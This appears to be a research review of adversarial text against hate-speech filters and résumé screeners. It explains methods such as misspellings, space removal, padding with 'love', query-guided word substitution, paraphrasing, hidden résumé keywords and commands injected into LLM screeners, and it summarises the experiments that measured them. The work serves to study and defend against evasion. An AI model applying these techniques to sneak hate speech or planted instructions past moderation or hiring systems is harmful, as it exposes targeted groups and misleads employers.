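# Adversarial text against hate-speech filters and résumé screeners: methods, experiments and evidence from real use

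## What do hate-speech filters and résumé screeners decide, and what counts as manipulating them?

Hate-speech filters and résumé screeners are programs that sort writing before a person reads it, or in place of a person. Social media companies use filters to find posts that attack people for their religion, race, sex or another part of their identity. Employers use screeners to rank job applications. The writers have a stake in the result, and some try to manipulate the program by rewording a hateful post so that the filter allows it, or by adding words to an application so that it ranks higher. Researchers call this adversarial text, meaning any text that someone writes or alters so that an automated system misjudges it, while a human reader still understands the intended meaning or sees nothing unusual.

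### How a filter scores a post

Most definitions of hate speech depend on the target as much as the tone. The United Nations definition, which *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adopted for its tests of detectors, covers language that attacks or demeans people because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, gender or another identity factor. OpenAI, which offers developers a free moderation service, classifies hateful content about a group without protected status, such as chess players, as harassment rather than hate.

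A hate-speech classifier is a program that scores text for hatefulness. To build a conventional one, developers collect many posts, have people label them, and adjust the program's internal numbers until its scores match the labels as often as possible. Ben Good, Meta's director of content policy, described this older method as feeding in masses of violating and harmless content so that the system can match patterns, according to Jewish Insider's *Meta defends content moderation policies* (2026). Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also classify hate speech, and Good said they grasp context and coded language better.

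The score usually lies between 0 and 1. Perspective, a free tool that Google's Jigsaw unit released in 2017, gives its main score for "toxicity", which Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as rudeness or disrespect likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Toxicity is broader than hate speech; a separate "identity attack" score comes closer. According to a passage from Perspective's documentation that a user copied to GitHub, a score of 0.8 means that about 8 in 10 readers would find the comment toxic. The score therefore estimates how many people would object to a comment rather than how severe it is, so a mildly rude remark that everyone finds rude can outscore a vicious one that only half recognize as toxic.

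Much of the research relies on Perspective. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) sorted 223 papers by how they used the tool. Of these, 83 evaluated it, while most of the rest used it to measure or filter toxic text. Jigsaw will shut it down on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so a good part of the published evidence will soon describe a product that nobody can use.

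A filter's score has no effect until someone sets a threshold. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports a trial on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor in which posts with a Perspective score of 0.70 or more disappeared from the newsfeed. The comment software described in Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* has a default threshold of 0.8, so a post scoring 0.75 would disappear from the newsfeed in the Nextdoor trial but appear under Coral's default. OpenAI warns customers that they may have to recalibrate their own rules when it upgrades the underlying model, so wording that passes before an upgrade may fail after it.

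### What happens after the score

On a large platform, the classifier is one part of a longer process. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system that decides whether to delete it, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. That decision depends partly on how certain the prediction is. Facebook (2021) required high confidence for automatic removal, and reduced the spread of less certain cases or flagged them for review. Meta ranks posts awaiting human review by severity, by how fast they are spreading and by how likely they are to break the rules.

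Users can report posts that no classifier caught, but Meta's software settles some reports without human review. On Reddit, volunteers moderate each community. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) describes a single queue where they see both user reports and posts caught by AutoModerator, a tool that matches text against fixed patterns.

The two Nextdoor trials show that the order of these steps makes a large difference. In 2022 Nextdoor filtered a comment only after a member had reported it and a model had predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. Views of offensive comments fell by only 12 percent, probably because people had read many of the comments before anyone reported them. In the later trial, Nextdoor scored posts almost as soon as members wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95 percent. A member who manipulates the score gains more under the later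 design, because the score alone decides who sees the post in its first hours.

Platforms disagree about how much to leave to software. Perspective's developers, on their Conversation AI site, advised against using the tool for automated moderation because it made too many errors. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), by contrast, sets out a phased change to "AI-first enforcement", in which people keep the most complex decisions and users can still report and appeal. Some Meta employees say the change is causing mistakes, especially outside English, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), which relays reporting by The Guardian. Meta answers that its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and catch 10 percent more violations.

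As a middle course, a platform can use a classifier only to decide which posts reviewers look at first. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, ran classifiers on a representative sample of tweets and found no threshold that caught most of the hate without also catching a great deal of harmless text. But about half of the hateful tweets scored in the top 3.2 percent. On a platform that works this way, a reworded post escapes review if it ranks so low in the queue that nobody gets to it, with no fixed threshold to get under.

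### How a screener ranks an application

Employers keep applications in an applicant tracking system (ATS), software that receives, stores, searches and sometimes scores them. Products differ, and an employer may use only some of the steps below.

The software first extracts the text from the file. A PDF stores its words separately from their colour, size and position, so extraction can pick up words that a person looking at the page cannot see. Concealment in résumés depends on this hidden text. The software next parses the text, sorting it into fields such as skills, experience and education. Keyword matching then checks whether those fields contain the terms the employer asked for.

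A similarity score is less literal. A language model turns the job advertisement and the résumé each into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts about similar things get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(J, R) = (J · R) / (‖J‖ ‖R‖)

Here J is the job's vector and R is the résumé's. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, used this measure to match 1,000 LinkedIn profiles with 1,000 job postings for an experiment. They dropped any pair that scored below 0.5 because they considered it an application nobody would realistically make.

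A language model can also judge the application outright. In the same experiment, a model received a job and a résumé and had to answer "not a match", "potential match" or "strong match". In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a model ten résumés at once and asked for a strict ranking from best to worst. A recruiter may then read only the top applications.

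The effect planted text can have depends on which of these steps an employer uses. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that a hidden command to the model is often dropped during parsing, because later steps use the parsed fields rather than the raw text. They suspect that a planted skill, by contrast, is placed in the skills field and counted there. They did not test this hypothesis.

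### Evasion and shortlist manipulation

Evasion means altering a text so that a filter that should flag it does not. Write s(x) for the score of the original post x, t for the threshold and x′ for the altered version. Evasion has happened when

s(x) ≥ t and s(x′) < t, while meaning(x′) = meaning(x).

Suppose a board-game forum bans contempt for chess players, and its filter hides every post that scores 0.70 or more. "Chess players are dull" scores 0.82 and is hidden. Its author then posts "people who push little wooden horses about all weekend are dull". Everyone on the forum knows this means chess players, but the post scores 0.41 and stays up.

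In shortlist manipulation the applicant alters an application so that its score or rank rises although the qualifications behind it are unchanged. With r(d) for the position of application d on the list, where 1 is the top, the condition is

r(d′) < r(d), while qualifications(d′) = qualifications(d).

Suppose a bakery advertises for someone with experience decorating cakes. An applicant who has none copies that line of the advertisement into their résumé in text too faint to see, and moves from seventh place to third although they still cannot decorate a cake.

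Each formula has two parts, one of which is harder to measure. The easier one is the attack success rate, the share of altered texts that get the wanted decision from the system, which a computer can count. This rate proves little by itself, since a program that replaced every hateful post with harmless text would reach 100 percent. For hate speech, the harder part is meaning preservation, whether people still read the altered text as saying what the original said. Measuring it requires asking people, and their answers will not settle every case because human annotators agree only moderately on what counts as hateful, as Tonneau and colleagues note.

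Success rates are also hard to compare across studies because each defines success differently. Mu and colleagues count any step up their three-level scale. Baxi and colleagues count any gain in rank, so moving from ninth place to eighth is a success even if the employer interviews only three people. In *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026), an attack succeeds if the screener obeys the planted instruction, if the score rises by more than 10 points out of 100, or if the verdict moves into the most favourable class.

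### Borderline cases

Read literally, the formula for shortlist manipulation also covers honest applicants. An applicant with years of experience in "accounts payable" who writes "invoice processing" because the advertisement does will probably rise in a keyword ranking without gaining any qualifications. This differs from manipulation because the screener had underrated the applicant, so the new wording corrects a misjudgement rather than causing one, and because a recruiter reads the same true words as the software.

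A hidden list of skills that the applicant really has is harder to classify. It may even make the score fairer, but it gives the software information that the recruiter can't see. When Zhang and colleagues checked suspicious résumés by hand, they asked whether the text was in the file, whether a reader could see it, and whether it looked like a deliberate attempt to influence screening. They didn't ask whether it was true, so a list like this would count as manipulation. A visible lie would not, because it would mislead a human reader just as well. Barach treats it as a problem of truthfulness, to be solved by checking the claim.

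Filters have a similar problem with speech that is offensive but permitted. One example, from the forum software Discourse, is an affectionate message with a swear word in the middle, which Perspective's standard toxicity score would flag. The filter would be wrong to flag it, so someone who replaces the swear word to get the message through isn't hiding hatred. Such mistakes are common. In the tweets that Tonneau and colleagues studied, 38 percent of those with the top 0.5 percent of hate scores were offensive but didn't attack a protected group.

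Some systems even prompt people to reword their comments. The Coral Project software warns a commenter whose draft scores above the threshold, lets them revise it, and posts the new version if it scores low enough. A commenter who removes an insult may end up with the same score as one who rephrases it, and only someone who reads the comments can tell which of them evaded the filter.

### What studies mean by "prompt injection"

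In security research, prompt injection usually means planting text in material that a language model will process, so that the model does what the text's author wants instead of what its operator asked. Studies of résumés extend the term in several ways.

| Study | What the planted text contains | Can a human reader see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Commands to the model, or skills, experience and copied job requirements | No |
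| Mu and colleagues | Commands, keywords, invented experience or manipulated job text | No, or it looks innocent |
| Baxi and colleagues | One sentence of praise, or one command | Concealment plays no part in the test |
| Barach | Commands | Usually not, though one variant is in plain view |

Two narrower terms avoid most of the confusion. Instruction injection is text that tells the screening model what to decide, while data injection is hidden skills, experience or copied job requirements, with no command. Zhang and colleagues found hidden "prompt injections" in about 1 percent of real résumés, but more than nine in ten of those contained no instruction. Most were keyword stuffing, which also works on software without a language model. Visible self-praise of the kind that Baxi and colleagues tested fits neither term, and many career advisers would call it a summary line.

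### Four kinds of evidence

A claim that adversarial text "works" can rest on any of four different findings. One is that the text fooled a research model, meaning a classifier or screener that the researchers trained or assembled themselves. Barach used a simulated screener with a built-in rule that it obeys any command reaching the wrong part of its prompt. All 72 manipulated documents succeeded against the undefended version, and Barach cautions against treating such numbers as a forecast for systems in use. Baxi and colleagues came closer to practice by using two real language models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. However, they wrote the screening prompt themselves instead of testing a product that an employer had bought, and they tested only one job, with synthetic applicants.

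Tests on commercial products remove that objection. Shen and colleagues, for instance, included Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service among their eight detectors. But these tests examine the product alone. A platform would choose its own score threshold and also use user reports and human reviewers, which might catch what the score missed.

Zhang and colleagues searched almost 200,000 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, and found text planted to manipulate screeners. The files did not record who got an interview, and the researchers chose not to test the planted text on live systems, so the study does not show whether any applicant benefited.

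The last kind of evidence is a measured change in a real outcome, such as a hateful post staying visible or an applicant getting an interview because of the altered words. Showing that the alteration caused the outcome requires a comparison with what would have happened to the unaltered text, and unaltered hate speech often stays up anyway. Tonneau and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from September 2022 and looked for them again five months later. Some 80 percent of the hateful ones were still online. A coded slur that stays up on such a platform is poor evidence that the coding worked, since the plain version would probably have stayed up too. Hateful posts can also stay up after people have noticed them. According to GCN's *Social media platforms fail to remove 70% of hate speech content*, Appeals Centre Europe, a body that settles disputes over platforms' decisions,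 found in more than two-thirds of its hate-speech rulings that platforms had left up hateful content that people had already reported.

Randomised trials can supply the missing comparison. In each of their trials, Grüning and Katsaros randomly assigned 100,000 Nextdoor users to a filtered or an unfiltered feed, although they were studying the filter and not attempts to evade it. Even a 95 percent drop in views of offensive posts produced no detectable change in how often people visited, what else they read or what they wrote. Changing a filter's decisions may therefore have little further effect. Similarly, in hiring, an applicant who hides keywords in a résumé and gets an interview might have got it without them, and one whose score rises may still be rejected when a recruiter reads the résumé.

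## Why can small changes of wording fool a hate-speech classifier?

A conventional hate-speech classifier splits text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or short runs of characters, depending on the program. During training, it learns to raise a post's score for tokens that appear mostly in posts labelled hateful and to lower it for tokens typical of harmless posts. A small change of wording can fool the classifier if it removes the few tokens that affect the score most, or if it adds enough tokens that have the opposite effect.

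### How tokens add up to a score

One of the simplest designs, logistic regression, adds up the weights of the tokens and converts the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Here w₁ to wₙ are the weights of the tokens and b is a starting value, usually negative because most posts are harmless. In the filter for the imaginary board-game forum that bans contempt for chess players, b is −1.5. In the post "Chess players are dull", "chess" weighs 0.8, "players" 0.5, "are" 0 and "dull" 1.7. Adding these to b gives a total of 1.5 and a score of 0.82, which is above the forum's threshold of 0.70, so the filter hides the post. If the program has no weight for misspelled words, misspelling "are" leaves the score unchanged, but misspelling "dull" lowers the total to −0.2 and the score to 0.45, so the filter lets the post through.

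Neural networks combine tokens in more complicated ways, and a word's effect can depend on its neighbours, but a few words still tend to dominate. Aggarwal and Zesch (2022), in *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, trained 12 classifiers of different designs and disguised words in hateful posts in 12 ways. On one collection of tweets, disguising a single random word lowered the F1 score by 3 percent on average. (F1 combines the share of hateful posts that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct; 1 is perfect.) Disguising the word that mattered most to a trained model lowered it by 13 percent, and disguising every word lowered it by 16 percent. The effect isn't always so concentrated in one word. On two of the three other datasets, disguising every word lowered F1 more than twice as much as disguising the top word. People can also guess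 which words matter. Three volunteers picked the words they would disguise to get past a filter, and a word list built from their choices lowered F1 on the tweets as much as inside knowledge of a model did.

A classifier can also give weight to the wrong words. According to *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020), most comments in Perspective's training data that named a race, religion or gender had been labelled toxic by annotators. Those labels were mostly right in context, but training on them made the identity words themselves count towards a toxic score.

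### Unfamiliar spellings

A word-based classifier has a fixed vocabulary and typically replaces every word outside it with the same placeholder. A misspelt insult therefore gets the placeholder's weight instead of its own. A character-based classifier is harder to fool this way because it weighs short runs of letters. Changing the middle letter of "checkmate", for example, alters three of its seven three-letter runs and leaves four intact.

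In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) showed that small changes of wording could fool a commercial product in the month it launched. They took nine rude phrases from Perspective's own demonstration page and altered the offensive words slightly, for instance by doubling a letter. The toxicity scores fell from between 79 and 91 percent to between 2 and 20 percent. When they instead added "not", so that the phrases no longer insulted anyone, the scores stayed between 65 and 84 percent. Both results make sense if the scores depended almost entirely on the rude words.

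The test was small and used mostly political insults, so it concerned toxicity more than hate speech. The method also depended on being able to keep changing a phrase and checking its score. Perspective was somewhat more robust to random misspellings.

### Altered word boundaries

Word-based programs usually split text at the spaces. Adding a space in the middle of a word produces two fragments, probably both outside the vocabulary. Removing every space turns the whole post into one unknown word, so the score depends entirely on the placeholder for unknown words. A character-based program loses only the runs of characters that included a space. A person can still read the result with some effort.

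### Dilution by harmless words

Dilution leaves the hostile words alone. Suppose the forum's filter scores each sentence separately and takes the average. "Chess players are dull" still scores 0.82. Its author adds two sentences about the weather, which score 0.10 each, and the average becomes

(0.82 + 0.10 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.34

The post now stays up, although the insult is unchanged. If a hostile sentence scores h and each of n harmless sentences scores c, the average is (h + nc) / (1 + n), which moves closer to c as more harmless sentences are added. A filter that used the highest sentence score instead would still give the post 0.82. Logistic regression has a related weakness, since words with negative weights can cancel out an insult, but neutral words don't affect its score.

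### The 2018 experiment on seven models

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tested all three weaknesses together in *All You Need is "Love"*. They rebuilt five published designs and trained one of them on three datasets, which gave seven models, two character-based and five word-based. The training data came from Wikipedia comments and several collections of tweets.

Even without an attack, the models did poorly on datasets they hadn't trained on. The six that sorted text into two classes had F1 scores, averaged over both classes, of 0.70 to 0.86 on posts from the dataset they had trained on, but 0.11 to 0.51 on the other datasets. When the researchers retrained the designs on each dataset in turn, all did about equally well, which suggests that the data and labels mattered more than the design. One model seemed unusually good at telling merely offensive tweets from hateful ones, but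 more than 40 percent of the words in an average offensive tweet were missing from its vocabulary, and it treated its placeholder for unknown words as harmless.

The researchers then used software to alter the hateful posts. They also tried adversarial training, which adds altered examples to the training data. The table gives the range of F1 scores that Gröndahl and colleagues report for the hateful class.

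| Change to the hateful posts | Character-based models | Word-based models | Character-based, after adversarial training | Word-based, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.43–0.76 | – | – |
| Letters swapped | 0.55–0.60 | 0.23–0.40 | 0.71 | 0.35–0.67 |
| Digits for letters | 0.59–0.61 | 0.00–0.19 | 0.73–0.74 | 0.33–0.77 |
| Spaces inserted | 0.75 | 0.04–0.43 | 0.71 | 0.34–0.66 |
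| Spaces removed | 0.54–0.56 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.75–0.76 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Common words added | 0.48–0.50 | 0.04–0.64 | 0.68–0.72 | 0.38–0.75 |

Changes to spelling and spacing hurt the word-based models far more, as expected from the mechanism. Added words hurt both kinds of model, but the padding was heavy, with 10 to 50 random words added to tweets that averaged about 20 words.

Adversarial training worked best where the alteration was predictable. Replacing letters with digits always changes a word in the same way, so a model can learn the new forms, whereas a long word can be misspelled in many ways. Adversarial training didn't help word-based models when the spaces were removed, because each new post became a single unknown word. The table only covers retrained models facing the same change they were trained on, so it doesn't show how they would perform against a new one.

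The paper's title comes from an attack that removed the spaces and added the word "love". All five word-based models fell to 0.01 or below, and the character-based ones fell to between 0.52 and 0.55. The researchers also tested Perspective on the nine phrases from 2017. The original misspellings worked less well than before, with scores of 0.38 to 0.94, which suggests that Google had updated the model. The "love" attack lowered all nine scores from 0.88 or more to below 0.40. The study involved no human readers, so the claim that the altered posts kept their meaning rests on the researchers' judgement and earlier research on reading.

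### Do classifiers judge prevalence or presence?

A post is hateful if any part of it is hateful, but Gröndahl and colleagues argue that a classifier decides by which kind of material makes up more of the text. They say this mismatch explains why padding a post with harmless words works. In principle, enough padding could make any text classifier give the wrong answer.

Some of their results don't fit this explanation neatly. Inserting a swear word into "You are great" raised Perspective's score from 0.03 to 0.82, so one word outweighed the three friendly ones around it. Padding with common words lowered one word-based model's score only from 0.50 to 0.48. Most of its non-hateful training examples were offensive tweets, so everyday words did little to make a post resemble them. Padding therefore works only if it resembles what a model has learned to treat as harmless, however much is added.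 Adversarial training also brought another model's score back up from 0.18 to 0.70, slightly above the original, which shows that a classifier can learn to discount padding.

The way a program combines its token scores also matters. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a detector of harmful prompts kept an almost constant score as 256 harmless sentences were added, once it gave high-scoring tokens more weight than a plain average does. But replacing the average may not fully solve the problem. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), researchers asked language models to pick out harmful sentences, keeping the number of these fixed while adding more harmless ones. The models found fewer of the harmful sentences and made more false identifications, although they had not been told to average anything. Prevalence thus describes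 a common failure fairly well, but the claim that it affects every classifier is too strong.

### Later tests on old detectors

In a bachelor's thesis at the University of Zurich, *Adversarial Attacks in German Hate Speech Detection*, Wunderlin (2022) repeated the experiment on 2,550 German posts, 213 of them hateful. The thesis tested Perspective's identity-attack score and HateMonitors, a research model that had done well in a 2019 competition. Both performed poorly even on unaltered hate speech. Perspective had an F1 score of 0.34, and HateMonitors reached 0.25 only when Wunderlin counted its "offensive" labels as hate. Swapping letters lowered Perspective's score to 0.24, and replacing letters with digits lowered both detectors' scores to zero.

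Perspective seems to have given the same score to text it couldn't process. With the spaces removed, more than 1,500 posts scored exactly 0.702, regardless of content. Adding "Liebe", the German for love, lowered their score to 0.071. Wunderlin suspects that Perspective still used something like the placeholder for unknown words. Removing the spaces alone didn't get these posts past the filter, because the thesis used a threshold of 0.65, and it also caused many false alarms.

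Wunderlin also tested the nine English phrases again. This time the "love" combination pushed only one of them below 0.40, which the thesis takes as a significant improvement since 2018. That conclusion depends on the threshold, because all nine altered phrases scored between 0.36 and 0.64 and would have stayed visible under the 0.70 threshold in the Nextdoor trial. Eight of them had scored above 0.70 before they were altered.

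Kahu and Ahuja (2025) report in *All You Need is "Leet"* that they evaded detection for 86.8 percent of hateful text. The paper appeared online in 2025 but is a student class project whose references stop in 2019. They tested the version of Perspective available then and HateSonar, a logistic regression model trained on one of the tweet collections that Gröndahl and colleagues had used. They altered tweets from 2014 and 2015.

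The headline success rate also includes texts for which Perspective returned no score, which a platform could hold for review. Without them the figure is 79.8 percent, and for HateSonar it is 68.2 percent. A drop from "toxic" to "maybe toxic" counted as a success. To check whether the hateful meaning had survived, Kahu and Ahuja showed some altered sentences to their classmates, who agreed unanimously that it had. The result shows how fragile those two detectors were around 2019, but it is weak evidence about filters in 2025.

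Perspective has changed since then. *Critical Perspectives* (2023) describes a "new generation" model, published in 2022, as the one in use. In the developers' tests, which Wunderlin summarizes, that model also did badly on disguised English comments. When each letter had a 50 percent chance of being replaced, the model's score for ranking toxic comments above harmless ones fell from 86.1 to 58.7, where guessing would score 50. Further training on disguised text recovered almost all of the loss.

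### What language models change

Newer classifiers break an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces from their vocabulary, so a misspelling rarely removes all the information in the word. In *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026), two such models kept F1 scores of 81 and 86 percent on tweets with random characters inserted at a rate of 15 percent. However, random noise is an easier test than changes aimed at the words that most affect the classification. Changes to spacing also remain a problem. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025), a model trained on disguised Korean text misclassified 27 percent of posts with sound-alike spellings, but 35 percent of those with altered spacing or syllable structure.

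General-purpose language models have seen so much informal writing that they can often understand common respellings. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, disguised 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation in seven ways, each at five strengths, to make 700 versions. Seven language models then judged whether the statements were misinformation. GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80 percent of those disguised with character substitutions at the greatest strength, which altered about half of each sentence. For six of the seven models, the researchers estimated that half the statements would escape detection only at strengths beyond those they tested.

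Code words worked much better. When the researchers replaced the four most important words, 80 percent of the statements got past GPT-4o-mini. But when they asked the same model to recover the original wording, a single code word cut its success to 40 percent. Fillies and colleagues see a trade-off: heavier disguise gets past more filters, but fewer readers understand it. They tested this only on models, and a community that shares a code may understand it easily. The pattern is also untested for hate speech.

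*Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that even minor misspellings lower language models' performance at answering questions, though the effect is smaller in larger models. Still, someone trying to evade a language-model moderator gains less from altering letters and has more reason to change the words themselves, as in the attacks by Shen and colleagues that *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeats. Changing words is more likely to obscure the meaning, because readers can recognise a misspelt insult more easily than an unfamiliar substitute.

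## Does paraphrased hate speech get past current detectors, and is it still hateful?

A paraphrase rewords a whole sentence, so it can remove every word that a detector has learned to flag and still keep the message, but it often loses the message. When Shen and colleagues had a small language model paraphrase hateful texts, between 82 and 94 percent of the paraphrases got past each of three detectors. Fewer than half of the paraphrases they checked still expressed hatred of the same group. Replacing a few words in each text instead got more texts past the detectors, and a larger share of them still expressed hatred of that group.

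### The HateBench experiment

For their HateBench project, Shen and colleagues collected 3,641 hateful texts about 34 identity groups, all written by language models. They picked 120 at random from those that all three detectors flagged: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation model and TweetHate, a research model that anyone can download.

Detectors generally do better on machine-written text than on real posts. Perspective's F1 score was 0.82 on the HateBench collection but 0.68 on posts by people, and OpenAI's fell from 0.85 to 0.63. The experiment also leaves out hate speech that would get past the detectors without rewording, because they flagged all 120 original texts.

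The simulated attacker could not see how a detector worked, but could submit texts and read the scores. A program altered each text in five ways. Four of them replaced individual words with misspellings, synonyms or a mixture of the two. For these, the program first tested how much the score depended on each word, then replaced the most influential words one by one until the detector stopped flagging the text. For the fifth, BLOOMZ-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, paraphrased the whole text, with instructions to keep its meaning.

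The paraphrases got past Perspective and TweetHate about 83 percent of the time and past OpenAI's model 94 percent of the time. The best word-substitution method succeeded about 97 percent of the time on all three detectors and changed only about one word in nine. Misspellings alone succeeded least often, 73 to 78 percent of the time.

These attacks needed repeated feedback from the detector, with word substitution taking an average of 207 to 329 queries per text and paraphrasing 11 to 19. Someone posting on a social network usually sees only whether the post stays up, and might reach a posting limit long before trying hundreds of versions. To avoid these queries, the researchers prepared attacks on a local copy of a detector, but these fooled the real one far less often, in 21 to 51 percent of cases. They also asked language models to write subtler hate speech from the start. This fooled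 some of the weaker detectors in the study, but OpenAI's model and TweetHate could still detect it.

### How many texts both passed and stayed hateful?

Three members of the team rated 450 altered texts, based on 30 originals, to see how often a text evaded detection only because it was no longer hateful. They counted a text as "equivalently hateful" if it was still hateful and attacked the same group. This standard is looser than "equivalently" suggests, because a much milder version could meet it.

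Between 73 and 93 percent of the texts with substituted words met the standard, depending on the detector, but only 35 to 44 percent of the paraphrases did. On the imaginary board-game forum, word substitution might turn "Chess players are dull" into "Chess players are tedious", which is the same insult. A poor paraphrase might be "Chess can be dull", which gets past the filter but no longer insults the players.

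Multiplying the two shares gives a rough rate of effective evasion:

effective rate = share that passed × share of those that were still hateful

Against Perspective, this gives

paraphrase: 0.824 × 0.348 = 0.29

word substitution: 0.966 × 0.733 = 0.71

So about 29 percent of the paraphrases both evaded detection and stayed hateful, compared with about 71 percent of the texts with substituted words. The table shows the same calculation for every alteration and detector.

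| Alteration | Passed | Still hateful | Both: Perspective | Both: OpenAI | Both: TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | 73–78% | 76–88% | 59% | 64% | 61% |
| Synonyms and misspellings | 78–85% | 85–100% | 72% | 74% | 78% |
| Dictionary synonyms | 88–93% | 71–83% | 67% | 75% | 68% |
| Best word substitution | 97–98% | 73–93% | 71% | 90% | 84% |
| The same, leaving group names alone | 85–96% | 95–100% | 81% | 92% | 95% |
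| Paraphrase | 82–94% | 35–44% | 29% | 42% | 33% |

Texts altered by word substitution lost their meaning mostly when the program replaced the name of the targeted group. Detectors give these names a lot of weight, so the program tended to change them early, and the resulting text sometimes attacked nobody in particular. When Shen and colleagues stopped the program from changing group names, fewer texts got past the detectors, so the attack success rate fell. But nearly all the texts that got past were still hateful, so the effective rate rose on all three detectors.

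The calculation only works if the raters' percentages refer to texts that had passed. This seems to be the case, because 8 out of 23 is 34.8 percent, and no whole number of texts out of 30 gives that figure. With so few texts, the margin of error is wide. A standard 95 percent interval for 8 out of 23 runs from about 19 to 55 percent, which would put the effective rate for paraphrases against Perspective between 15 and 45 percent. Even 45 percent is well below the estimate for word substitution, but the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

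These figures are not an upper limit on how well paraphrasing can work. BLOOMZ-3B is tiny by current standards, and newer models are much better at rewording a passage without losing its point. The procedure may also have favoured bad paraphrases. The average of 11 to 19 queries per text suggests that the program kept generating versions until one passed, and a version that is no longer hateful is especially likely to pass. A better model would produce more faithful paraphrases, but detectors might therefore catch more of them, so its effective rate can't be predicted from HateBench.

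### The 2026 replication

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, published in September 2026 by a team at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, repeated the experiment. On the same 120 texts, most of the success rates against Perspective and TweetHate were within a percentage point of the originals, and word substitution was again the most successful method. On 120 new texts from the same collection, success rates were about 6 points lower on average, and paraphrases passed Perspective and TweetHate 80 percent of the time.

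The team thinks the original texts were too easy to disguise, because of the two thresholds used for OpenAI's model by Shen and colleagues, who selected texts that scored at least 0.055 but counted a text as having passed once it scored below 0.37. Six of the 120 texts already scored below 0.37, so they passed unaltered. Shen and colleagues seem to have left these six out of their success rates, which fit a total of 114 texts. But other texts may have started just above 0.37, where a small change was enough. The difference in thresholds can't fully explain the lower success rates on the new texts, because success also fell on Perspective, where the threshold stayed the same. With samples of 120, chance could account for several percentage points of the drop.

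The replication makes it even less certain how many paraphrases stay hateful. The Potsdam team rated ten paraphrases per detector and found that 30 percent were still equally hateful for Perspective (35 percent in the original study), 70 percent for OpenAI's newer model (originally 44) and 80 percent for TweetHate (originally 39). For TweetHate, the new figures would raise the effective rate from 33 to 71 percent. Both teams used the same starting texts, paraphrasing model and instruction, so the gap probably comes from small samples or differences between the raters. For Perspective, where the two studies agree, five of the ten paraphrases no longer attacked the original group.

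Paraphrasing was at least faster than word substitution. On Perspective's free service, which limited the team to one request per second, a paraphrase took about 19 seconds per text, while the best word-substitution method took more than five minutes. The team also found paraphrases the most fluent of the altered texts, so a moderator who would notice a strange synonym may see nothing odd in a paraphrase.

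### Which of the detectors are still available?

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI shut down the model that Shen and colleagues had tested, and it recommends omni-moderation as the replacement (*Deprecations*). OpenAI still offers this newer model, which is based on GPT-4o (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, 2024).

The Potsdam team also tested the September 2024 version of omni-moderation and found it slightly more robust. Attack success rates differed from those against the old model by about 5 points on average. The improvement was clearest for word substitution that left group names unchanged, where the success rate fell from 96 to 83 percent. The rate for unrestricted word substitution rose from 97 to 99 percent, but only seven of the ten texts the team rated were still as hateful as the originals. The rate for paraphrases hardly changed, falling from 94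 to 92 percent.

Shen and colleagues told Jigsaw and OpenAI about their results, and both companies acknowledged them, but Perspective was about as easy to fool in the replication as before. Jigsaw will shut Perspective down at the end of December. It stopped accepting new requests for access after February and won't help existing customers move to another service. TweetHate has no shutdown date, since researchers can run their own copies, as the Potsdam team did.

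### Rewriting real posts with feedback

HateBench used machine-written texts and a small paraphrasing model, so it is a limited guide to what determined users can do now. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is closer to real use. The team, at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, collected 5,002 real posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-services platforms. Each post was worded to disguise its meaning, got past moderation and was later reported by a user. Because the collection leaves out failed attempts, it can't show how often evasion works on those platforms.

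The posts fall into five categories: abuse, pornography, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising that lures users elsewhere. Moderation experts wrote down what each post really meant and how the poster had disguised it. The researchers then sorted the posts into 229 groups with similar content and disguises, and looked for a rewriting strategy that would work for a whole group.

The search ran for up to twelve rounds. In each round, a language model rewrote a group of posts using the current strategy. The moderation model being tested decided whether to block each new version and gave its reason. Another model compared the new version with the original and rated how well it preserved the harmful meaning, from 1 to 5. Another analyzed the failures and proposed a new strategy, which replaced the old one only if it raised the group's overall score. Real users also revise blocked posts, but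 platforms rarely give them such detailed explanations.

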